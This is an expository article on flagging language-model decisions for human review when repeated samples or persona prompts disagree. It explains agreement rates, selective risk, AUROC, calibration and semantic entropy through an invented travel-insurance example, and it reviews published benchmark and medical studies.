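# Disagreement between a model's answers as a signal for human review

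## The check and the argument behind it

Organisations that use a language model to make decisions, for instance about insurance claims or social media posts, have to choose which of its answers a person should check. One method is to ask the model the same question several times, or have it answer in several roles, and compare the answers. If they match, the system acts on the answer, and if they differ, the case goes to a human. The method needs only the model's text output, so it works with commercial models whose inner workings the user cannot see, but it requires running the model many times per case. In a workflow with human reviewers, a model's usefulness depends both on its accuracy and on whether it signals the decisions it is likely to get wrong, as *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) argues for content moderation.

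Suppose an insurer uses a language model to approve or deny travel claims. A customer bought a policy in March, cancelled a trip in June because of a chest infection, and wants her 1,400 euros back. The policy covers cancellation due to illness but excludes conditions that existed at purchase, and her medical file shows asthma since childhood. The prompt contains the policy, the doctor's letter, and an instruction to reason for a few sentences and finish with "approve" or "deny". The insurer runs the prompt ten times. Nine runs end in "deny" and one ends in "approve", on the ground that an infection is not asthma.

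A model can give different answers to the same prompt because the software draws each word at random. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, the software draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A complete answer produced this way is called a sample. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one.

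$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If "infection" has probability 0.8 and "asthma" 0.2 at *T* = 1, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at *T* = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at *T* = 2. Near *T* = 0, the most likely word is almost always chosen and the runs stop differing. A single early word can strongly affect the decision, because reasoning that starts from the infection tends to end in approval and reasoning that starts from the asthma tends to end in denial.

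Nine in ten of the model's answers agree on a denial, an agreement rate of 0.9. The insurer's rule accepts the most common answer when at least eight in ten samples give it, so the insurer sends the denial without anyone reading the file.

The check takes its sampling method from self-consistency, a technique for improving a model's answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) drew 40 samples per question, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model, and returned the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. They also found that accuracy was highly correlated with the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer, and suggested that low agreement could serve as a sign of low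 confidence. The use of agreement as a doubt signal grew out of that suggestion, which is separate from the claim that voting improves answers. Either could be true without the other.

The insurer now tries a panel, running the same model once under each of five persona prompts, which tell it to answer in a given role: an adjuster who applies the policy's wording, a physician, a fraud investigator, a consumer advocate, and a lawyer who handles appeals. The model answers "deny" under the adjuster, investigator and lawyer prompts, and "approve" under the other two. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) built a panel of this type for content moderation, running one model under five prompts that emphasized harm, context, community norms, free expression and law. They counted a panel as agreeing only when at least four of the five decisions matched. The insurer's panel doesn't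 meet that standard, because only three of its answers match. The system therefore withholds the denial and places the file in a reviewer's queue, a step called escalation.

### Scoring the check on ten cases

The two checks treated one file differently, but that file alone cannot show which did better. Judging them requires a batch of cases with known correct answers. The table lists ten invented claims, each with ten samples and an auditor's later finding.

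| Case | Samples giving the most common answer | Most common answer | Correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | approve | approve | right |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | deny | deny | right |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | approve | approve | right |
| 4 | 10 of 10 | deny | approve | wrong |
| 5 | 9 of 10 | approve | approve | right |
| 6 | 9 of 10 | deny | deny | right |
| 7 | 8 of 10 | approve | approve | right |
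| 8 | 7 of 10 | approve | deny | wrong |
| 9 | 6 of 10 | deny | deny | right |
| 10 | 6 of 10 | deny | approve | wrong |

Without any check the model decides all ten and gets three wrong. With the insurer's rule of eight in ten it decides cases 1 to 7 and escalates the rest. Coverage is the share of cases that the model still decides, here 7/10, or 70%. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Only case 4 is wrong among the seven, so the selective risk is 1/7, about 14%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the two quantities as

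$$\phi = E[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(x)\,g(x)]}{\phi},$$

where *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system accepts case *x* and 0 if it escalates it, and *ℓ*(*x*) is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Moving the threshold trades one quantity against the other:

| Samples that must agree | Cases accepted | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 6 | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
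| at least 7 | 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| at least 8 | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| at least 9 | 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| all 10 | 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% |

Making the rule stricter lowers the risk until coverage falls to 70%. After that the risk rises again, because the rule throws out right answers while case 4, which is wrong in all ten samples, stays in. The risk at a single threshold does not show this reversal. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) makes the general point that the risk at one preset threshold can help to inform a user but does not describe how well a system separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

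*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment with agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Each agent ran each task three times, and the system answered only when all three runs agreed. With Llama, Claude and GPT-5, accuracy was 87–88% at 54–62% coverage, so the selective risk was 12–13% and roughly four in ten tasks would go to human review. Accuracy on the accepted tasks was 6 to 14 points above the baseline, whereas a majority vote over the same three runs gained at most 2 points.

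AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. The ten cases contain three wrong answers and seven right ones, which makes 21 pairs. A pair counts 1 if the wrong answer has the lower agreement rate, ½ if the two rates are equal, and 0 otherwise.

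- Case 4, at 10 of 10, ties with cases 1, 2 and 3 and loses to the other four: 1.5.
- Case 8, at 7 of 10, lies below every right answer except case 9: 6.
- Case 10, at 6 of 10, lies below six right answers and ties with case 9: 6.5.

The sum is 14, and 14/21 is 0.67. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score would be 1. Ties are common when there are few samples and only two possible answers. Five samples, for example, then allow only three agreement rates (3/5, 4/5 and 5/5). *SCOPE* (2026) tested five-sample agreement on models that judge which of two responses is better, and the AUROC was at or below 0.5 in five of six test conditions. The majority vote still improved accuracy there, whereas among the agents it had added little and the filter had worked.

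Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. If someone reads an agreement rate of 0.9 as "90% likely to be right", about 90% of such answers ought to be right. In the table, four cases have an agreement rate of 1.0 and three of them are right, a gap of 0.25. The gaps at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Weighting each gap by its share of the cases gives

0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.23,

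which statisticians call the expected calibration error. For the agents in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* it ran from 0.09 to 0.17. Poor calibration need not spoil an escalation rule. Squaring every agreement rate in the table would alter the calibration and leave the order of the cases as it was, and with it the AUROC and every attainable pair of coverage and risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv accordingly ask of a confidence score only that it rank cases, and *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes the same independence. Calibration matters once somebody wants to read the score as a probability, for example to weigh the expected cost of an error against the cost of a review.

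### Wrong answers and contested cases

The travel claim from the beginning is missing from the table and would be hard to include because it is a contested case. Two experienced adjusters with the whole file in front of them might disagree about whether an infection in an asthmatic "arises from" a pre-existing condition, and neither would be mistaken. But if the model in case 8 overlooked that the customer cancelled before the policy began, its answer is wrong, because anyone who checks the dates will deny the claim.

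A flag may be meant to catch mistakes or to find cases on which people disagree, and studies generally test only one of these. Wang and colleagues scored answers against an answer key. Wawer and Chudziak had no such key and tested against human disagreement. They took 1,000 comments from a hate-speech corpus that preserves each annotator's rating, measured the spread of ratings for each comment, and used their method to look for the quarter with the widest spread. Their AUROC of 0.64 for ten-sample agreement is the probability that a comment from that quarter gets a lower agreement rate than a comment from the rest. It does not measure how often answers are wrong, so it cannot be meaningfully compared with the 0.67 from the insurance table. Wawer and Chudziak add that annotators may also differ because a comment lacks context or someone labelled it carelessly, so even a good prediction of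 human disagreement is an imperfect guide to conflicts of value.

The two targets also require different things from the reviewer. A wrong answer needs someone with better information or more care, and a second reviewer should reach the same result. A contested case needs someone with the authority to decide, and a second reviewer may well decide differently. Less disagreement is not always an improvement. The insurer gains if samples stop varying because the model now reads the dates correctly, but if a panel stops splitting on the asthma question, the insurer may only have lost the sign that the question is contested.

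### The four premises

Where the aim is to catch wrong answers, the case for the check comes down to an argument with four premises.

1. Wrong answers vary between samples.
2. Variation signals error and not harmless ambiguity.
3. Persona prompts reveal doubt that resampling misses.
4. A human decides the flagged case better than the model.

If all four claims hold, sending split cases to people removes errors, and adding a panel removes more. A check that uses only resampling needs every claim except the one about personas.

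The idea that wrong answers vary comes from Wang and colleagues, who hypothesized that sound lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to arrive at the same answer, and that faulty ones are less likely to. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), repeats this as an intuition that incorrect paths are likely to be diverse and to end in random errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that even if only 30% of samples are right, the right answer wins the vote as long as the wrong ones scatter. For example, if ten wrong answers each get 7% of the samples, the right one wins easily, but the agreement rate is only about 0.3, which would correctly suggest doubt.

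An approve-or-deny decision has only one possible wrong answer, so wrong samples always agree with each other. Let *p* be the probability that one sample on a given case is right. With many samples, the agreement rate tends to the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, so a case with *p* = 0.9 and a case with *p* = 0.1 both show about 0.9. The rate measures how far the model is from an even split, but not whether it favors the right answer. For binary decisions, the premise therefore has to be the weaker claim that cases with a very low *p* are rare. Overall accuracy cannot establish this. A model with *p* = 0.7 on every case is right 70% of the time, but so is a model with *p* = 1 on 70% of cases and *p* = 0 on the other 30%, and resampling the second model would never produce a disagreement. Case 4 is an example of such a self-consistent error, with a wrong answer in every sample.

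Variation can also come from harmless sources. Two samples may word the same answer differently, a problem that semantic entropy addresses by grouping answers with the same meaning before measuring their spread. The input may also be ambiguous. A receipt dated 03/04 may be read as April in one sample and March in another, and each answer is correct for its reading. In the table, case 9 is right although only six of its ten samples agree. Agreement thus seems to be a modest sign of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve combinations it tested, but none above 0.6. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) describes the failure of agreement to track correctness in agents as already reported by others. A weak signal may still be useful for sorting a queue. Trusting the top of the ranking is riskier. *Confidence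 Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that, on programming problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the 10% of answers with the highest agreement across ten samples were wrong 13% of the time.

The argument for personas is that they vary the instructions, while resampling varies only the words of the answer. If the prompt leads the model to treat the exclusion clause as decisive, it will probably do so in most of the ten runs. A physician prompt brings up the cause of the infection, which answers to the plain prompt may hardly ever mention. One objection is that the insurer wrote the disagreement into the prompts. A role told to protect customers and a role told to look for fraud will disagree even over files that contain no real doubt. Wawer and Chudziak read a split only as evidence that the decision is sensitive to the prompted perspective. Their five prompts also use the same model, so all five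 answers may miss the same things. In their sample, 762 of the 1,000 comments fell short of four-in-five agreement, so a rule using the vote alone would have left the model to decide only 24% of them. The sample was stratified and came from a hate speech corpus, and everyday traffic would presumably split less, but a rule that sends three quarters of cases to reviewers filters out very little. Their method also compares the written justifications, which a vote count discards, and looks for comments on which the reasons were similar but the decisions differed.

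None of the measures above takes account of whether people decide the flagged cases better than the model, though that sounds like the safest of the four claims. Selective risk counts errors only among accepted cases. The rule of eight in ten, for example, escalates cases 8, 9 and 10, and the model was right on one of them. A reviewer who gets all three right reduces the whole system's errors from three in ten to one in ten, leaving only the error on case 4. A reviewer who gets one right leaves the total at three, and the insurer has paid for the review. To reduce errors, the reviewer has to beat the model's accuracy on the flagged cases, not its overall accuracy. In this table that accuracy is low, at one in three. A score that ranks poorly flags many cases that the model had right, so the reviewer has to be more accurate to improve on it. The flagged cases may also be hard for people. Wawer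 and Chudziak tested their flags against ratings already in the corpus and list the lack of a study with professional moderators among their limitations.

### Query by committee and the reject option

Asking for help where several learners disagree is older than language models. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed training a committee on the same examples, then asking a teacher about an input that half the members label positive and half negative. Each member is drawn at random from all the rules that fit the examples so far, so the teacher's answer eliminates roughly half of the remaining rules, and with a large committee each question yields nearly one bit of information. In their two toy models, the error falls exponentially with the number of questions, but only as an inverse power when the questions are chosen at random. They assumed that the learners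 can represent the teacher's rule exactly, so that a split always means missing knowledge and the teacher always knows better. An insurer can't assume that every split over a claim comes from missing knowledge, or that its reviewers always know better.

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, derived the best rule for deciding when a classifier should decline to answer. As Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) restate it in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, the classifier rejects a case when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, and the case typically goes to a person. This rule gives the best possible tradeoff between errors and rejections if the class probabilities are exact. Fumera and colleagues show that a single threshold for all classes no longer guarantees the best tradeoff when the probabilities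 are estimated, and the agreement rate among a model's answers is at best an estimate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, prove a stronger guarantee for unanimity. A classifier never errs if it answers only where every classification rule consistent with its training data agrees, provided that the true rule is one of them. This guarantee does not extend to ten samples from one language model, because they do not make up such a set of rules.

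## Measuring disagreement among repeated samples

Sampling a model ten times on the same prompt gives a rough estimate of how likely it is to return each answer. Several measures turn that estimate into a single number. They differ mostly in how they decide whether two answers are the same, and in whether they need anything from the model besides its text.

### Counting answers

The agreement rate needs the least. If *a*₁ to *a*ₘ are the final answers in *m* samples, it is

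$$A=\max_{a}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a),$$

where the indicator is 1 if a sample gave answer *a* and 0 if it gave another. Self-consistency returns the answer that reaches this maximum, so anyone who already votes over samples gets the agreement rate for free. The only other requirement is a rule for finding the final answer in the text. Wang and colleagues prompted their models to finish with "The answer is", and in arithmetic problems took the first number after those words. They note that the method works only where answers come from a fixed set, unless someone supplies a way to tell whether two free-text answers agree.

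A plain count gives every sample equal weight, even when the model assigned some a higher probability than others. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its text, corrected for length. PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on the grade-school problems with weighted votes and 74.4% with the plain count. The weights made almost no difference because the model had assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions.

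Vote entropy takes in the whole count, including the answers that lost. With *p̂ₐ* for the share of samples that give answer *a*, it is

$$H=-\sum_a \hat p_a \log \hat p_a .$$

Entropy is 0 when all samples agree and reaches log *k* when they are spread evenly over *k* answers. Using natural logarithms, the insurer's nine denials and one approval have an entropy of 0.33 nats, and a split of six to four has 0.67. For an approve-or-deny decision, entropy rises exactly when the agreement rate falls, so the two measures rank cases identically and have the same AUROC.

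When there are more than two possible answers, the agreement rate and entropy can rank cases differently. Suppose the insurer asks the model how much to pay and takes ten samples per claim. On one claim, five samples give 1,400 euros and five give 1,200. On another, six give 1,400 and the remaining four each give a different sum. The agreement rate is 0.5 on the first claim and 0.6 on the second, so ranking by agreement sends the first claim to review first. The entropies are 0.69 and 1.23, so ranking by entropy sends the second claim first. Which order is better depends on which kind of split more often accompanies an error, and the insurer can find that out only from cases with known answers.

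### Grouping answers by meaning

Neither count works on free text. If ten samples give the same answer in ten different wordings, vote entropy takes its highest possible value, 2.30 nats. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping the samples by meaning before counting them. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A small language model trained to judge entailment compares the answers in both directions. It also takes the question as input, because an answer like "asthma" makes a claim only in reply to a question such as "Why did she cancel?"

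The probability of a meaning *c*, given the prompt *x*, is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts *s* that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings:

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x),\qquad SE(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x).$$

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when each wording counts as a separate answer, and 0.33 when the two Paris answers are grouped because they mean the same thing.

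This version requires the probability that the model gave to each word, which some commercial services don't provide. It also needs a correction for length, because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and so shrinks as the text grows. The usual correction is to average the log-probabilities per word. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this practice has "little theoretical justification". They offer a discrete variant that avoids both problems by using the share of samples in each group as that group's probability. It performed about as well in their tests.

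Suppose the insurer asks the model why the customer cancelled. Six samples say that she had a chest infection, three say that she had an asthma attack brought on by a chest infection, and one says that the doctor's letter gives no reason. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

The score depends heavily on the grouping. An asthma attack brought on by an infection implies an infection, but not the reverse. A checker that wrongly treats the implication as running both ways will merge the two groups. If three of the six infection answers add "in June", a strict checker will separate them from the other three, because the shorter answer does not imply the date.

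| Grouping of the ten answers | Group sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Asthma answers merged with infection answers | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| Dated infection answers split off | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 1.31 |
| Every wording counted separately | ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

Merging answers that differ in meaning is the worse mistake here, because it hides the difference that decides whether the exclusion clause applies and makes the case look no more doubtful than a vote of nine to one. Splitting answers that agree wastes a reviewer's time. Farquhar and colleagues describe a real case in which a model said that a British broadcaster launched its digital service on "1 October 1998" in some samples and in "1998" in others. Their procedure treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

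Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found the entailment judgements right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other. But a single case involves many such judgements. Ten answers form 45 pairs, though the procedure compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. If the group of six above arrives first, then the three, then the one, that leaves 12 pairs. If mistakes were independent, which they surely are not, all 12 judgements would be right only about half the time. The shortcut also assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A model's judgements may not follow this rule, so the groups may depend on the order of the answers.

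### Checking long answers sentence by sentence

A two-page summary of a claims file is too long for either approach, since hardly any two samples will mean exactly the same thing and one false sentence may sit among many true ones. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, score every sentence separately. They take one main response, draw *N* further samples with the same prompt, and compare each sentence with each sample. In the variant that did best, a language model reads a sample and answers whether it supports the sentence. The value *x* is 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for anything else, and the score of sentence *i* is the average:

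$$S(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_i^{\,n}.$$

A sentence that finds support in 14 of 20 samples scores 0.3. A cheaper variant replaces the language model with an entailment classifier and averages the probability of contradiction, computed from the classifier's raw scores for contradiction, *z_c*, and entailment, *z_e*:

$$P(\text{contradict})=\frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}}.$$

The formula leaves out the classifier's third label, neutral, which matters when a sample omits a fact. The first variant tends to count the omission against the sentence, because the sample does not support it. In the second, the result depends on which of the two remaining scores is larger. The other three variants compare sentences by similarity, by quiz questions, or by how rarely their words occur in the samples. All five work without access to the tested model's probabilities.

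Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia passages, mostly about people. Annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The results are areas under the precision–recall curve, on a scale to 100. On this measure, unlike AUROC, a random score gets the share of false sentences, here 73.0. The variant that questions a language model reached 93.4 and the entailment variant 92.5, while GPT-3's own word probabilities reached 87.5 at best. Few applications have such a high share of false sentences, so a harder task in the same paper is more informative. That task was to find wholly false sentences in passages that were not invented throughout. A random score would get 29.7, and the best variant reached 53.2. Comparing the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real article instead of with samples raised this to 65.3. An insurer that holds the medical file would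 therefore do well to check a summary against the file before checking it against other summaries.

Farquhar and colleagues handle long answers differently, because two sampled biographies may cover different parts of a person's life without contradicting each other. They split the text into claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and draw three new answers to each question. They then compute the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies of 21 little-documented people, this method separated true from false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

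### How many samples

Disagreement often doesn't show up in a small number of samples. If a model would deny a claim 90% of the time, the chance that five sampled answers all deny it is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

| True share of the most common answer | All 5 samples give it | All 10 give it | All 20 give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |

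The insurer would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives one time in ten. Five identical answers are therefore weak evidence that the model always gives that answer, though they make it unlikely that its answers are evenly split.

Entropy calculated from a small sample also tends to be too low. A true split of 90 to 10 has an entropy of 0.33 nats, but the calculated value averages 0.22 with five samples and 0.27 with ten. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that discrete semantic entropy was too low at the sample sizes people typically use, compared with a reference that used 100 samples and the model's own probabilities. A standard correction, which *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) applies to sets of five samples, adds (*K* − 1)/(2*m*) nats, where *K* is the number of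 different answers observed and *m* is the number of samples. This adds 0.1 for two answers among five samples but nothing for a unanimous set, so it doesn't help in the cases where disagreement is most likely to be missed. More elaborate estimators also estimate how many answers have not yet appeared, but *SENECA* (2026), which proposes one for small samples, notes that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general.

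Chance also affects cases near the threshold. Under the insurer's rule of eight in ten, a claim on which the model's true share is 0.8 passes in 68% of checks and goes to a reviewer in the other 32%. The insurer could therefore treat two customers with identical files differently, or treat the same customer differently on different days. Taking more samples narrows the range of claims affected but doesn't eliminate it.

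The number of samples needed depends on their use. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10 for voting, since most of the gain in accuracy comes early. But voting requires only the most common answer, while measuring doubt also requires finding the less common ones. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough for semantic entropy. Manakul and colleagues found that going from 4 samples to 20 raised the correlation with human judgements of whole passages only from 0.76 to 0.78. Small numbers of samples therefore seem adequate for roughly ranking cases, but less so for a rule that accepts a case because all its samples agree.

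### Temperature and cost

The agreement rate depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose that the model answers in one word and, at *T* = 1, gives "deny" a probability of 0.9. By the rescaling formula, that probability is 0.99 at *T* = 0.5 and 0.75 at *T* = 2. Ten samples are then unanimous in 88% of checks at *T* = 0.5, 35% at *T* = 1 and 6% at *T* = 2, although neither the file nor the model has changed. When the model reasons before it decides, the temperature affects every word of the reasoning, and the effect on the decision is harder to predict. In both cases, a threshold set at one temperature is not equivalent to the same threshold at another.

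Kuhn and colleagues found the best AUROC on trivia questions at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures produced more varied answers, which covered more of the possible meanings, but more of the answers were wrong. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details. They also drew one extra answer at 0.1 and treated it as the model's actual answer, using the other ten only to measure disagreement. A system that does this may return an answer that few of its samples share, so it should at least check that the returned answer falls into the largest group of samples.

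The cost per case depends on the measure, and with free text the comparisons can cost more than the samples.

| Measure | What it needs from the model | Further checks with ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate, vote entropy | Final answers from a fixed set | None |
| Semantic entropy | Text and word probabilities | Up to 45 pairs, in two directions |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Text | Up to 45 pairs, in two directions |
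| Sentence-level comparison | Text | One per sentence and sample, so 80 for eight sentences |

In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) itemize the cost of measuring disagreement. They drew 15 answers per question from GPT-4o and had the same model compare every pair in both directions, for a total of 210 checks. At $10 per million tokens (the word pieces by which providers charge), the answers cost about $0.11 and the checks $0.61. The total of $0.72 per question is small compared with the cost of a radiologist's time, and the delay is about six seconds because the calls can run in parallel. Kuhn and colleagues limited the computation needed for comparisons by using a model with 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the one that wrote the answers.

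### The benchmark results of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy with OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. With ten samples, the AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA, where the model answers trivia questions from memory, and 0.77 on CoQA, where it reads a passage first. Counting the distinct meanings instead gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the samples had 3.9 distinct meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right, but on CoQA the averages were only 1.8 and 1.3. A model's answers vary less when it has a passage to read, even when they are wrong, and an insurer's model always has a file to read.

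The study by Farquhar and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature*, made the method widely known. It covered 30 combinations of six models with five datasets: trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles, life sciences, search queries and arithmetic word problems. The models belonged to the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and each dataset supplied 400 test questions. A further model, GPT-3.5, judged whether answers entailed each other. Averaged over all combinations, the AUROCs were as follows:

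| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Probability that the model gives to "true" when asked about its own answer | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The models date from 2023, and the design suited the method. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. This left mostly questions on which a model that doesn't know the answer has to guess, and guesses vary. The researchers call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and state that their method does not help where a model is consistently wrong. They also observed that asking the model about its own answer worked better in larger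 models, so semantic entropy's lead of 0.09 may not have lasted.

### Tests in medicine and in grading

In June 2026, Han, Shin and colleagues wrote in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* that health care lacked established methods for assessing a model's confidence. Repeated sampling has done well in at least one study of diagnosis. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (2026) ran the open model GLM-4.5-Air repeatedly on 551 cases. Agreement among the diagnoses predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for the probability that the model gave to its diagnosis. Agreement also did better than a score for how certain the model's wording sounded. Correct diagnoses mostly had close to full agreement, and errors were more common when agreement was lower.

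On medical examination questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found that the probability a model gave to its answer had an AUROC of 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for GPT-4o. When a model answers without reasoning first, the probabilities of the possible answers match the frequencies that unlimited sampling at *T* = 1 would produce, so an organisation that can read them needs only a single run. Confidence that a model states as a number did poorly in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026), which analysed 2,298 image-level predictions from three models looking for fractures in X-rays of children's wrists. Gemini 1.5 Pro reported a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. GPT-4o was on average more confident when it was wrong (65) than when it was right (56), and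 Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 79 in both cases. All of these models are old by now, so stated confidence may have become more reliable since.

Wienholt and colleagues tested a filter on GPT-4o's and GPT-4.1's answers to 706 radiology questions, 500 from a public benchmark and 206 about the diagnosis in clinical images. They discarded every question whose discrete semantic entropy exceeded a threshold. Their stricter threshold was 0.3 using base-10 logarithms, which equals 0.69 nats. Even that threshold keeps a question whose answers split nine to six, because the entropy of that split is 0.29.

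| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 706 questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Coverage at the 0.3 threshold | 47% | 71% |
| Accuracy on accepted questions | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Wrong answers that the filter accepted | 79 of 341 | 158 of 319 |
| Right answers that the filter rejected | 110 of 365 | 46 of 387 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages. Wienholt and colleagues give the accuracy of GPT-4.1's accepted answers as 63.8%, but their results for the two datasets combine to give 68.3%, which also fits their reported gain of 13.5 points. At the same threshold and temperature, the filter stopped about three quarters of GPT-4o's errors and half of GPT-4.1's, so they advise calibrating the threshold for each model.

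Filtering raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the public benchmark from 59% to 79%, but much of the gain came from changing the mix of question types. The benchmark contains equal numbers of questions about the imaging method, the plane, the organ and the abnormality. Before filtering, GPT-4o was right on 82% of the method questions and 14% of the abnormality questions. Filtering kept 114 of the 125 method questions but only 11 of the 125 abnormality questions. If accuracy within each type had stayed the same, the new mix alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 73%. A hospital that sent all abnormality questions to a radiologist would have reached 74% on the rest, about three quarters of the improvement, without drawing any extra samples.

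Sampling sometimes failed outright on abnormality questions, the hardest type. GPT-4.1's answers to 31 of these questions passed the filter, but only 3 were correct, a lower rate than before filtering. Models that have learned a common misconception also repeat it across samples. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy with five samples on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of such misconceptions.

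Agreement among samples can be far too high to read as the probability that an answer is right, even when it ranks answers usefully. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) turned sample agreement into confidence scores for several models, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and compared the scores with the share of right answers. All the models were overconfident, especially the smaller ones.

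False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In *VERGE*, Hooman et al. (2026) had a model search clinical notes for early symptoms of colorectal cancer and flagged the cases in which it found none but its yes-or-no decision had high entropy. They computed the entropy from the probabilities of the alternatives, not from repeated samples. The model had missed symptoms in 53 of the 571 flagged cases, so a reviewer would have to read about eleven notes to find one miss. Hooman et al. attribute the high entropy to notes that were ambiguous or hard to interpret. Whether eleven notes is too many depends on how much harm a missed symptom could do.

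Outside medicine, *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025) applied semantic entropy to the grading of 2,750 short answers written by school pupils. It compared entropy with the difference between human graders' scores, which measures disagreement among people rather than errors by the model. The relation held across subjects but varied considerably in strength, partly perhaps because of task design. A school that wanted to use entropy to choose which answers get a second grader would have to test it separately in each subject.

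## Errors that every sample repeats

In case 4 of the insurer's table, all ten samples were wrong in the same way, so the premise that wrong answers vary does not hold for errors like this one. The value of the check depends on how common such errors are and whether something else, such as a second model, would reveal them.

### Spread and distance from the truth

Suppose the insurer asks the model ten times how much to pay on each of two claims, both worth 1,400 euros. The answers on the first claim lie between 880 and 920 euros. The answers on the second lie between 1,000 and 1,800 euros and average 1,400. Any measure of spread ranks the second claim as more doubtful, although every answer on the first is about 500 euros too low.

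The error of sample *k* on case *j* has two parts,

$$e_{jk}=b_j+u_{jk},$$

where *b* is the model's average error on the case and *u* is the distance of one sample from that average. Subtracting one sample's error from another's leaves only the difference between their *u* terms. The average error cancels, so comparing samples with each other cannot measure it.

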